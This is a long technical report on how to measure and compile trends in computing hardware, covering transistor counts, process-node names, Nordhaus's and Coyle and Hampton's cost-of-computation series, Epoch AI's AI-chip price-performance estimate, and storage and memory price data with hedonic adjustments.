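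Counting transistors by package also requires leaving out memory. Nvidia's 2016 P100 had about 15 billion transistors in its processor, but roughly 150 billion including the memory beside it. All the figures in the table above exclude memory.

Multi-chip products predate the AI boom. In 1993 IBM's POWER2 had 23 million transistors spread over eight chips, while Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million on one. Rupp listed AMD's Epyc as the processor with the highest published transistor count in early 2018. Its 19 billion transistors were spread over four dies with 4.8 billion each.

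### Density and node names

A die's transistor count is its transistor density multiplied by its area, so a record count may reflect only a larger die. The most extreme case is the Wafer Scale Engine, which Cerebras made in 2019 from almost an entire silicon wafer. It had 1.2 trillion transistors, about 31 times what the two-year doubling trend predicts for that year, so it seemed ten years ahead of schedule. A forum post, *Has Moore's Law actually slowed down?*, cited it as one of the developments that complicate the question. But it had about 26 million transistors per square millimetre, the same as Nvidia's V100 GPU from 2017.

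Larger chips have also contributed to the ordinary trend. Danowitz and colleagues calculated that in the 25 years after Intel's 386 processor of 1985, transistors shrank almost 4,000-fold in area while the number per processor grew 16,000-fold. The second figure looks too high. The 386 had 275,000 transistors, so a 16,000-fold increase would mean a processor with 4.4 billion, but the largest in Wikipedia's list for 2011 had 2.6 billion. With that chip, the count rises 9,500-fold and transistor area falls 2,200-fold. The count still grew by about four times the factor by which transistor area shrank, and the newer die was five times as large as the 386's.

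Names such as "5 nanometre" once referred to the length of a feature on the chip, but they are now just labels for successive generations and can't be used to measure density. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fits about 171 million transistors into a square millimetre with its 5-nanometre process, which puts them about 76 nanometres apart.

Treating process names as lengths leads to large errors. Intel made the 4004 on a 10,000-nanometre process, and TSMC makes the H100 on one called 4 nanometres. If both were real lengths, transistor density should have risen by a factor of 2,500 squared, or 6.25 million. It rose by a factor of about 520,000, which is about a twelfth of that.

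Companies also use the same process name for different transistor densities. Intel's 10-nanometre process has about 101 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly twice as many as TSMC's process of the same name. Intel later sold a version of its process as "Intel 7", for which Wikipedia lists the same density.

A published transistor density may describe either a process or a finished chip. Process figures are for tightly packed standard circuits, but a real chip also contains memory cells and connections to the outside, which take more room. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while Wikipedia lists 197 million for TSMC's 4-nanometre process. Switching from chip figures to process figures partway through a series would therefore make density appear to double when it hadn't.

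### Which chips to include

In 2023 Apple's A17 phone chip had 19 billion transistors and AMD's largest AI chip had 153 billion. That eightfold difference equals three doublings, or six years of Moore's law. A data series that starts with desktop processors and ends with AI chips will therefore exaggerate growth.

The usual transistor-count series change chip type over time. CPU DB covers mainly desktop, laptop and server processors. Our World in Data takes the highest count from Rupp's files, whatever the chip, and its last value of 58.2 billion matches a multi-chip AMD GPU called Aldebaran. The switch makes little difference here, because Apple's M1 Max, a single-die laptop chip from the same year, had 57 billion, but the gap could be larger in other years. The safest approach is to choose one class of chip and one rule, such as the largest single-die GPU released each year, and apply it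 throughout.

### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Public data are weakest on cost, the subject of Moore's original argument. Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor* takes its transistor prices from Intel and market-research reports from December 2002. It also divides these prices by clock speed, and the clock speeds for 2001 to 2016 come from an industry roadmap published in 2002. The later part of the chart is therefore a forecast and can't show whether costs kept falling.

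For more recent years the evidence is mostly competing claims. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation. Intel maintained that its own was still falling. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because manufacturers keep their costs and most of their prices confidential.

The cost per transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. According to figures in Wikipedia, TSMC's transistor density rose by 78% between its 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, so the cost per transistor fell only if the cost of a square millimetre rose by less than 78%.

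If each of the B200's two dies costs as much to make as an H100 die, the silicon cost per transistor fell by 23% in two years, before counting the cost of joining the dies. On a simple reading of Moore's law, in which the transistor count doubles every two years at no extra cost, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 50%. So the number of transistors in a package can keep to the historical trend while the cost of each one falls much more slowly, or not at all. Forecasts of how much computing a given budget will buy should start from the prices of complete chips.

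## Where to find data on the cost of computation

No single public series tracks the cost of computation from early computers to AI chips. The best long series, by the economist William Nordhaus, starts with hand calculation and ends in 2006. Epoch AI's sales data support a price trend for AI chips only from 2023. Academic work on processors and GPUs covers most of the years between. Several of the long series reuse the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent series would be.

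### Moravec's list and Kurzweil's chart

The roboticist Hans Moravec compiled the list of machines that many later charts draw on. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) plots the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and links to the data. The unit is millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per $1,000, where an instruction is one basic command to a processor, such as adding two numbers.

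To compare mechanical calculators with modern computers, Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gave the formula as

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator estimates how many bits of information one operation involves, where word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The formula is practical because records of these few facts survive for almost every computer since 1940, but it ignores most of what modern computers do besides arithmetic.

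Moravec's curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In the caption to *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), he described a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, which is a doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, which is a doubling every two years. He put the doubling time in the late 1990s at one year. The points for 1987 to 1994 came from students in a computer architecture class at New York University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) contains the forecast for which he made the curve.

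Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who also forecast machine intelligence from such curves, made a similar chart of calculations per second per $1,000. Its source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's online list and his 1988 book *Mind Children*, alongside computer histories, magazine articles and enthusiasts' timelines. Kurzweil's list doesn't match points to sources, so readers can't tell how many points came from Moravec. Moravec's list is also a source for a companion chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*. For anyone who needs numbers, Moravec's list is the better starting point.

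### Nordhaus's series and its extension to 2022

Nordhaus also began with Moravec's work, but found that the data had little documentation and some errors. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he therefore set out to check the figures against original sources. His collection grew from 107 devices in 2001 to 187 in 2002 and 253 in the 2007 article. The spreadsheet has 14 sheets and includes much of the documentation of sources, conversions and calculations that other series lack.

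The usually quoted growth rate, 55% a year since 1940, comes from the first draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001). The published article gives 45% a year since 1945, but this is a logarithmic rate, which means multiplying by e^0.45, or 1.57, each year. In ordinary terms it is 57% a year, a doubling every 1.5 years, so the published estimate is not lower than the draft's.

Nordhaus measured the cost of using a computer rather than its purchase price. He calculated a yearly capital cost from 10% real interest and 10% depreciation, added running costs, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. This method affects the level of the series far more than its growth. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of his 2001 chart differed from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected a labelling error. More likely, Nordhaus priced a second of use, since 2,000 hours contain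 7.2 million seconds, which is close to the size of the discrepancy.

No single speed test works for both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus chained several measures together. He used addition times for the early period, formulas like Moravec's for the middle, and benchmarks (standard sets of timed programs) for recent years. Errors could build up at each link. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person when those times were put into Moravec's formula, and 410 billion times as fast in the chained series. The two figures are close, but the check covers only arithmetic.

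The oldest data are much less reliable. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. The series also uses the prices of whole computers. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. If the other parts get cheaper more slowly than the processor, the series understates progress in computation itself.

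Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022 using prices of processors instead of whole computers. They took speeds from SPEC, a family of benchmarks used mainly for servers, and prices from websites that track processors. They also printed logarithmic rates, but in base 10, whereas Nordhaus used natural logarithms. The table converts both to ordinary growth in computing per constant dollar:

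| Period | Source | Rate as printed | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 45.1 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 42.5 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 36.3 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 21.6 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 74.3 | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 60.8 | 84% | 1.1 |
| 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton, processors | 19.5 | 57% | 1.5 |
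| 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, processors | 9.0 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton, processors | 1.4 | 3% | 21 |
| 2006–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 14.2 | 39% | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 8.1 | 21% | 3.7 |

Without the conversion, progress would seem to fall by two-thirds, from 60.8 to 19.5, at the switch from one series to the other. With the conversion, it falls from 84% to 57%, partly because the two series use prices for different products.

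The 3% figure for processors after 2015 is an average of four benchmarks, one of which implies that computation got more expensive. Without that benchmark, the average is about 9%. Coyle and Hampton concluded that progress slowed only from the mid-2010s. Their processor figures don't fit this conclusion well, since annual growth had already dropped from 57% to 23% after 2005.

The growth rate of Coyle and Hampton's combined index for processors and GPUs depends heavily on the GPU share of computing, which they had to assume because nobody had data on it. Between 2015 and 2022, the index grew by 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, and by 21% if they made up half. A forecaster interested in AI can avoid this assumption by using data on AI chips alone.

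### How much the long series share

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four efforts to measure the long-run trend. It found that since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOPS per dollar (FLOP/s in this report's notation) tenfold every 7.7 years. Those rates equal 58% and 35% a year. Over twenty years, the first rate gives a 10,000-fold gain and the second about a 400-fold gain.

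FLOP/s is closer to what AI needs, but there is less evidence for its long-run trend. The estimate of tenfold growth every 7.7 years comes from a single analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. The only alternative AI Impacts had was a Wikipedia table that implied tenfold growth every four years. The table had only two entries from before 1990, and AI Impacts tried for half an hour to substantiate its latest figure but couldn't.

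The MIPS estimates agree better, with two showing a tenfold improvement in 5 years and the third in 5.6. But both 5-year estimates go back to Moravec's data. One is from Nordhaus's 2001 draft, and the other, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, extends a dataset by Koh and Magee that came largely from Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's processor data instead, so their 5.6-year estimate is the more useful check.

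*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* also uses Koh and Magee's dataset, and found that doubling times had been shrinking. Moravec's curve also bends upwards, but the two results share so much data that they barely count as independent evidence. The paper's team posted the data as CSV files in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so it is easy to reuse.

Nordhaus's 2007 series relies less on Moravec's data than the draft that AI Impacts reviewed did. Its data on early computers come largely from US Army surveys and Kenneth Knight's studies, and its later data, up to 2003, from McCallum. It therefore overlaps somewhat with Sandberg and Bostrom's data. Nordhaus's spreadsheet is a useful source for McCallum's processor data, which have a separate page.

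AI Impacts found much slower progress in the years up to 2017. The cheapest hardware was then improving at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or roughly 15% to 26% a year. Coyle and Hampton's estimate of 21% a year for GPUs after 2015 falls within that range. An 80-year average of 50% or more a year is therefore a poor guide to progress in any particular decade.

### Data on AI chips

Epoch AI keeps a catalogue of over 180 AI chips. It includes chips used to train notable AI models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and others clearly designed for machine learning, but not ordinary processors. Specifications come from the manufacturers' datasheets. Launch prices, where Epoch AI could find them, come from news coverage and price archives.

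Epoch AI has a second dataset, *AI Chip Sales*, that covers the number of chips sold, which the catalogue doesn't show. It breaks sales down by company, chip and period. Most of the figures are estimates because chip designers rarely disclose exact numbers. Epoch AI published the dataset on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

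The methods differ by company, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*:

- For Nvidia and AMD, they start from reported revenue, divide it among chip models and then divide by an estimated price. AMD disclosed over $5 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2024, but not which models it came from.
- For Google, they estimate what it paid Broadcom, the company that arranges production of its TPUs (Google's own AI chips). They divide that by a price built up from the cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin.
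- For Amazon, they start from two large data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own design. They take this to be around half of the total, which they put at 2 to 3 million.
- For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates, which can be far apart. For 2025 they settled on about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

If the first method assumes too low a price for an AMD chip, dividing revenue by that price overestimates the number of chips. Estimated spending stays the same, so estimated performance per dollar is too high.

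Our World in Data combines the catalogue with US consumer prices to make its chart of GPU performance per dollar. The chart includes only GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train models with over a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is convenient for comparing individual chips, but it has no sales data, so a chip that few people bought counts as much as a bestseller.

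| Source | What it covers | Years | Last update | Licence | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines | 1900–1997 | 1998 | None stated | List of numbers online |
| Nordhaus | Speed and cost of 253 devices | 1850–2006 | 2007 | Article under copyright | Excel |
| Coyle and Hampton | Cost of computation on processors and GPUs | 2000–2022 | 2023 | Some inputs under copyright | Promised to a Cambridge repository |
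| Epoch AI, chip catalogue | Specifications and some prices of over 180 AI chips | Deep-learning era | Continuing | CC BY | CSV, ZIP |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Estimated sales by company and chip | Mostly since 2023 | November 24, 2026 | CC BY | CSV, ZIP |
| Our World in Data | 32-bit FLOP/s per 2024 dollar, from Epoch AI's catalogue | As in the catalogue | October 2025 | CC BY | CSV |

### How Epoch AI arrived at 49% a year

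In 2026 Epoch AI used both of its datasets to estimate how much more computing performance each dollar spent on AI chips was buying. The calculation covers 24 chips and has one formula, which it applies to each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Σ means the sum over all chips sold in that quarter. The top of the fraction is the chips' total performance, and the bottom is the total amount buyers paid for them. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip's measured performance therefore stays the same if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

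Epoch AI also published a table of spending and performance per dollar for the main chips, which is enough to redo the sum. It sets the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 to 1 at its 2025 price. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s (0.63 on this scale), $1.83 billion on H100s (0.80) and $1.19 billion on other chips (1.28). The average, weighted by spending, is

(0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) / 3.78 = 0.92

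Repeating this for all twelve quarters gives the third column below. The last column is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those averages (a log-linear fit). "Blackwell" is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.71 |
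| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.79 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0.94 | 0% | 1.06 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0.98 | 0% | 1.17 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 1.03 | 0% | 1.30 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 1.29 | 20% | 1.43 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 1.60 | 47% | 1.58 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 1.96 | 60% | 1.75 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 2.27 | 72% | 1.93 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 79% | 2.14 |

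The fitted line rises by 49% a year, which matches Epoch AI's published estimate (90% interval 36% to 66%). The nominal rate is lower, at 45%, because inflation reduces a chip's real price each year even if its nominal price stays the same.

Performance per dollar grew at its average rate in hardly any quarter. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. It barely changed within each generation. For example, the figure for the GB200, a Blackwell chip, went from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year. The rise came mostly from buyers switching generations, and that switch was nearly complete by the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose by only about 2% between the last two quarters. Growth after 2025 therefore depends on when the next generation arrives and what it costs.

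### Why the end points give only 40%

A simpler method is to compare the first quarter with the last. Performance per dollar rose from 0.92 to 2.32, a factor of 2.5, over the 2.75 years between them. Since 2.5 to the power of 1/2.75 is about 1.40, this gives a growth rate of 40% a year instead of 49%.

The gap comes mainly from the first quarter, which lies 29% above the fitted line. The last quarter is also above it, but only by 9%. Starting from an unusually high point makes the later rise look smaller. The line rises from 0.71 to 2.14, a factor of 3.0.

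The first quarter was high partly because nearly a third of spending went to the "other" chips, which include Google's TPUs and offered more performance per dollar. By the end of 2023 their share had fallen to 13%, while H100s took 86%. A two-point estimate treats that early mix as typical. The fit uses all twelve quarters, but a straight line poorly describes a flat stretch followed by a steep one.

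### What the estimate leaves out

Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. If these improve more slowly than peak speed, users gain less than 49% a year. The prices are for the chip or module, without the rest of the server.

The calculation uses a single price for most chips throughout, with the exception of the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Actual prices vary by customer as well as over time. You et al. give a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for AMD's MI300X, with Microsoft reportedly paying around $10,000. The trend would also leave out discounts on older chips.

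How Epoch AI prices chips that companies design for themselves may matter more. Google and Amazon don't buy these chips on the open market, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed, which makes it look more than four times as cost-effective as the H100. Much of that advantage is Nvidia's profit margin, since even Nvidia's newer B200 probably costs only about $6,000 to produce.

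Epoch AI's table allows a rough test of how much this affects the trend. Removing Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e and refitting the line lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year, even though the two chips made up only 5% to 9% of spending in each quarter of 2025. The test probably exaggerates the effect because it removes the chips altogether instead of giving them a market price, and because it leaves older TPUs in the early quarters, since the table groups them with other chips. Still, the effect is large enough that a forecaster concerned with market prices should lean towards the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

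### Epoch AI's older figures

Older Epoch AI figures that still circulate measure something different from the newer 49% figure. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew 36% a year. This figure is for speed per chip, isn't adjusted for price, and counts each chip model once regardless of how many were sold. The increase from 36% to 49% is therefore not evidence that progress sped up.

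Epoch AI's earlier work on GPU prices drew on data collected by the Median Group (2018) and by Sun and colleagues (2019). Coyle and Hampton's GPU figures use the same data, so they can't serve as an independent check on Epoch's work. Coyle and Hampton's figures also stop in 2022 and measure only 32-bit speed, so they miss the gains from chips built to work with numbers shorter than 32 bits.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 49% a year over the nine years to 2025. The newer measure gives about the same rate for 2023 to 2025. The match is partly luck, since a different pair of chips would give a different rate, but it suggests that growth in those two years was not unusually fast for Nvidia's leading chips.

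## Compiling a consistent series

Before fitting a growth rate, anyone compiling a series has to decide which products to count, at which price and in which units. Each choice can change the result. In 2015 a terabyte of disk cost $32 according to one source and $51 according to another, and both figures were correct. The official index of microprocessor prices fell 6% a year between 2009 and 2013, while economists who adjusted for quality found a fall of 42% a year.

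### The best product or the average

The best product on sale reflects what engineers can make, but the average product sold lags behind it because customers take time to switch. According to Epoch AI's figures, for instance, Nvidia's new GB200 offered about a third more performance per dollar than the average AI chip sold at the end of 2024, because only a fifth of spending had moved to the new generation.

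"Best" can also mean several things, including the largest drive or the cheapest per terabyte. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which covers the storage company's purchases of about 265,000 drives, notes that each new drive size nearly always becomes cheaper per gigabyte than the previous size, but that this takes time. The largest drive on sale may therefore not be the cheapest per terabyte.

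Some charts plot the lowest price recorded so far. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) treats McCallum's data this way, so its line can never rise. The price surge of 2026 would appear as a flat stretch. A single erroneously low price would also keep the line too low until actual prices fell below it.

### Listing, contract or revenue per terabyte

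AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) quotes McCallum's disk price for May 2015 as $0.0000317 per megabyte, or about $32 per terabyte. IBM's figure for 2015 is $51 per terabyte, 61% higher. The figures differ because McCallum recorded the cheapest drive he could find, while IBM averages over every drive sold.

The two methods can also produce different trends. AI Impacts concluded from two charts of disk prices, one based mostly on McCallum's data, that prices had not dropped substantially since 2011. Over the same four years, IBM's average fell from $100 to $51, or about 15% a year. Both could be true if the cheapest drives stayed at about the same price while buyers moved to larger models that cost less per terabyte.

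A third kind of price is what a large customer pays under contract. Backblaze paid $114 per terabyte in 2009, $33 in 2017 and $14.40 in November 2022. The 2017 figure happens to equal IBM's average for that year. Backblaze says its contract price may be a dollar or two more per drive than the best retail offer, because it needs thousands of drives delivered on a fixed date.

Backblaze's rates of price decline need recalculating before use. It describes the fall since 2017 as "over 9% per year", which seems to come from dividing the total fall of 56% by the number of years. The compound rate is about 15% a year. Similarly, it calculates a fall of 0.52% a month since 2009, but prices fell from $114 to $14.40 in just under 14 years, a compound rate of about 1.2% a month.

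Rental prices depend on competition as well as hardware. Coyle and Hampton tracked what Amazon charged UK customers for two popular types of cloud computer. Adjusted for inflation and performance, these prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market. Someone who used only that period would attribute price cuts caused by competition to better hardware.

A single table can mix several kinds of price. In the 2025 figures from Lauhoff and Shahidi, the $15 for disk is an industry average, while the $2 for tape is the price of the cheapest cartridge, filled with compressed data. Disk therefore looks more than seven times as expensive as tape. Removing a compression factor of 2.5 raises the tape price to about $5 and reduces the ratio to three. Using the cheapest disk instead of the average would probably reduce the ratio further.

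### Which memory to track

Different kinds of memory can move in opposite directions. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compared high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to AI chips, with DDR4, an ordinary type of computer memory. They looked at the price of capacity and the price of bandwidth, meaning how much data the memory can transfer per second:

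| Memory | Period | Price per gigabyte | Price per unit of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2023–2025 | Rose 1.35-fold | Rose 1.35-fold |
| DDR4 | 2022–2025 | Fell to 0.54 of its starting level | Fell to 0.45 of its starting level |

The price per gigabyte of HBM rose by about 16% a year, while that of DDR4 fell by about 19% a year. A forecaster who applied the DDR4 trend to HBM in 2023 would have expected its price to fall to 0.66 times the starting level by 2025. It actually rose to 1.35 times the starting level, about twice the forecast.

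The direction of both trends is more reliable than the exact ratios. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value was presumably a forecast. The DDR4 prices come from McCallum's table, and the copy that Ma and Patterson reprint is labelled as ending in 2024.

Ma and Patterson attribute the 2026 surge in memory prices to unexpected demand and still expect HBM and ordinary memory prices to diverge in the long run. Whether or not that happens, anyone compiling the data should keep a separate series for each and include 2026 in both.

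The trend also depends on the unit used. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and its speed in doing so usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculating speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold but their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. Capacity and bandwidth can also improve at different rates within HBM. The largest HBM3E stack has twice the capacity of the largest HBM3 stack but only 1.5 times the bandwidth. If it cost twice as much, its price per gigabyte would be unchanged, but its price per unit of bandwidth would be about a third higher.

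### Adjusting prices for quality

Statistical agencies try to measure how prices change when quality stays the same. One method is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. It works well if sellers cut the price of old models when better ones arrive.

Intel stopped cutting the list prices of many of its processors after their release. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, collected Intel's list prices for desktop chips. Every model introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20% of those introduced between 2010 and 2012. If a chip stays at $200 while a new one at the same price runs 50% faster, a matched-model index shows no change, although a dollar now buys 50% more speed.

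A hedonic index handles this by comparing different models. It estimates how price depends on quality, then measures how much prices changed at a given quality. Byrne and colleagues used this equation for each pair of neighbouring years:

ln P = a + b ln S + d D

P is a chip's price and S is its score on the SPEC benchmarks. D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with performance, and d measures how much the logarithm of price changed between the years for chips with the same score. For 2010 to 2011, the estimate of d was −1.027, and e^−1.027 is 0.36, so quality-adjusted prices fell by 64%. Linking the changes for each pair of years produces the index.

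The table below compares the official microprocessor index, which uses the matched-model method, with two of their hedonic indexes. The hedonic indexes use only prices from each chip's first year on sale.

| Yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, using SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, using technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

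Over the last four years, the official index fell by a total of 22%, while the hedonic index based on SPEC fell by 89%. Byrne and colleagues couldn't tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving large customers discounts that its price lists didn't show. The official index would understate the fall in prices either way. If Intel had stopped cutting prices, old chips would sell badly, but their unchanged prices would still keep the average high. The recorded prices would be too high if Intel was giving unlisted discounts.

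The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on how it measures quality. The version in the last row of the table uses features such as clock speed (cycles per second), number of cores and memory on the chip. It fits the price data better than the SPEC version but shows a sharp slowdown after 2004. Clock speeds stopped rising around then because chips were getting too hot, and Intel improved performance in other ways that these features captured poorly. The SPEC version is therefore more believable, although only 177 chips, about half the sample, had published scores. Prices of chips with and without scores followed nearly the same trend under the official method, so the missing scores probably matter little.

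Even so, 42% overstates the yearly fall in the price per unit of speed. From 2007 to 2012 the estimate of b was about 2.6, so a chip twice as fast cost around six times as much, and the index values speed gains at that rate. Other figures in the same paper show that the average launch price fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, while performance rose 29% a year between 2004 and 2013. Together they imply that the price per unit of speed fell roughly 31% a year. A forecaster who wants to know how much computation a budget will buy should use this kind of ratio.

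Coyle and Hampton divided processor prices by SPEC scores. Converted to annual rates, their results show this adjusted price falling 19% a year between 2005 and 2015, while an official index of semiconductor prices fell 5% a year. After 2015 both fell about 3% a year. But the official index covers "other semiconductor devices", including wafers and heat sinks. It fell only about 6% a year between 2000 and 2005, while the official microprocessor index fell 48% a year for most of that period. Some of the gap therefore comes from comparing different products, not from official statisticians missing improvements in quality.

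The choice of test can reverse the direction of a trend. SPEC has "speed" tests, which time one task, and "rate" tests, which measure how many tasks a machine completes when running several at once. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of computation fell 11% a year on Coyle and Hampton's rate test for whole-number arithmetic, but rose 15% a year on their speed test for arithmetic with fractions. AI work divides easily into parallel calculations, so the rate tests are the better guide for AI forecasts.

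### Counting operations on shorter numbers

AI chips have become faster partly by using shorter numbers. Computers long used 32 or 64 bits for a number with a fractional part, but AI models often work well with 16, 8 or even 4. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up much less silicon, and the numbers take less time to move in and out of memory, so a chip can do more operations per second, though each handles less information. Every operation counts equally toward FLOP/s, so switching to a shorter format raises the figure even if nothing else about the chip improves.

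Nvidia's specifications show how large the effect can be. The table gives approximate peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, with the shortest floating-point format that each chip supports:

| Chip | Year | Shortest format | Speed in that format | Speed × bits | Speed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 16-bit | 312 | 5,000 | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 8-bit | 1,980 | 15,800 | 990 |
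| B200 | 2024 | 4-bit | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2,250 |

If a compiler takes the highest speed for each chip, performance grows 29-fold in four years, or about 130% a year. Multiplying each speed by the number of bits reduces this to a sevenfold rise, or about 64% a year. Keeping to 16 bits throughout gives the same answer, because on these chips each halving of length doubles the speed. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. A series should leave those out or use them for every chip that offers them.)

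By convention, the correction counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model trains equally well with 8-bit numbers, an 8-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, and multiplying by bit width understates progress. For work that needs 16 bits, extra speed at 4 bits does not help. A forecaster may therefore want one series at a fixed format and another at the format AI developers used each year.

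Multiplying by bits doesn't fully correct for every change of number format. The A100 does about 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. After the correction, the 16-bit figure is still eight times higher because it comes from separate circuits built to multiply matrices. Switching from one figure to the other partway through a series would create a jump even if the hardware hadn't changed.

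Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit speeds for GPUs because price-performance had followed similar trends in different number formats. This is reasonable as long as the whole series uses the same format. The problem of mixed formats predates AI. Early computers used many different word lengths, so Nordhaus converted their speeds into 32-bit units.

### Joining two sources

For most of these quantities, no single source covers the whole period, so a long series must combine at least two. Joining them without adjustment can create a false change. For example, joining McCallum's disk price for 2015 ($32) to IBM's for 2017 ($33) would show a slight rise, but in IBM's figures the price fell 35% over those two years.

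The usual remedy is to find a period that both sources cover and rescale one of them. In 2015 IBM's price was 1.6 times McCallum's, so dividing later IBM prices by 1.6 would remove the jump. Rescaling works only if the ratio is stable. AI Impacts' reading of the charts suggests that the cheapest disks cost about as much in 2011 as in 2015. If so, the ratio in 2011 was about three, and it is better to plot two separate lines.

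Benchmark scores can be joined more cleanly across versions, because the same machine can run both the old test and the new one. Coyle and Hampton linked successive versions of SPEC using computers that had scores on more than one version.

The Stanford dataset, which switches from McCallum's prices to Amazon's in mid-2024, uses strict rules to keep the products similar. It includes Amazon disks only from named consumer ranges, such as Seagate's BarraCuda and Western Digital's Blue. It excludes refurbished drives, old data-centre drives with new labels, and packs of several drives. It also removes McCallum's floppy drives and one multi-disk system that cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives sold in the same months.

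The memory series still has a small step where McCallum's prices meet the Amazon prices. Shim expects this because Amazon's cheapest clearance offer can be lower than the typical low price that McCallum recorded. Amazon listings also contain errors, such as a $130 solid-state drive listed at $4. For solid-state drives, Shim drops any month in which a model's price is more than 60% below its usual level.

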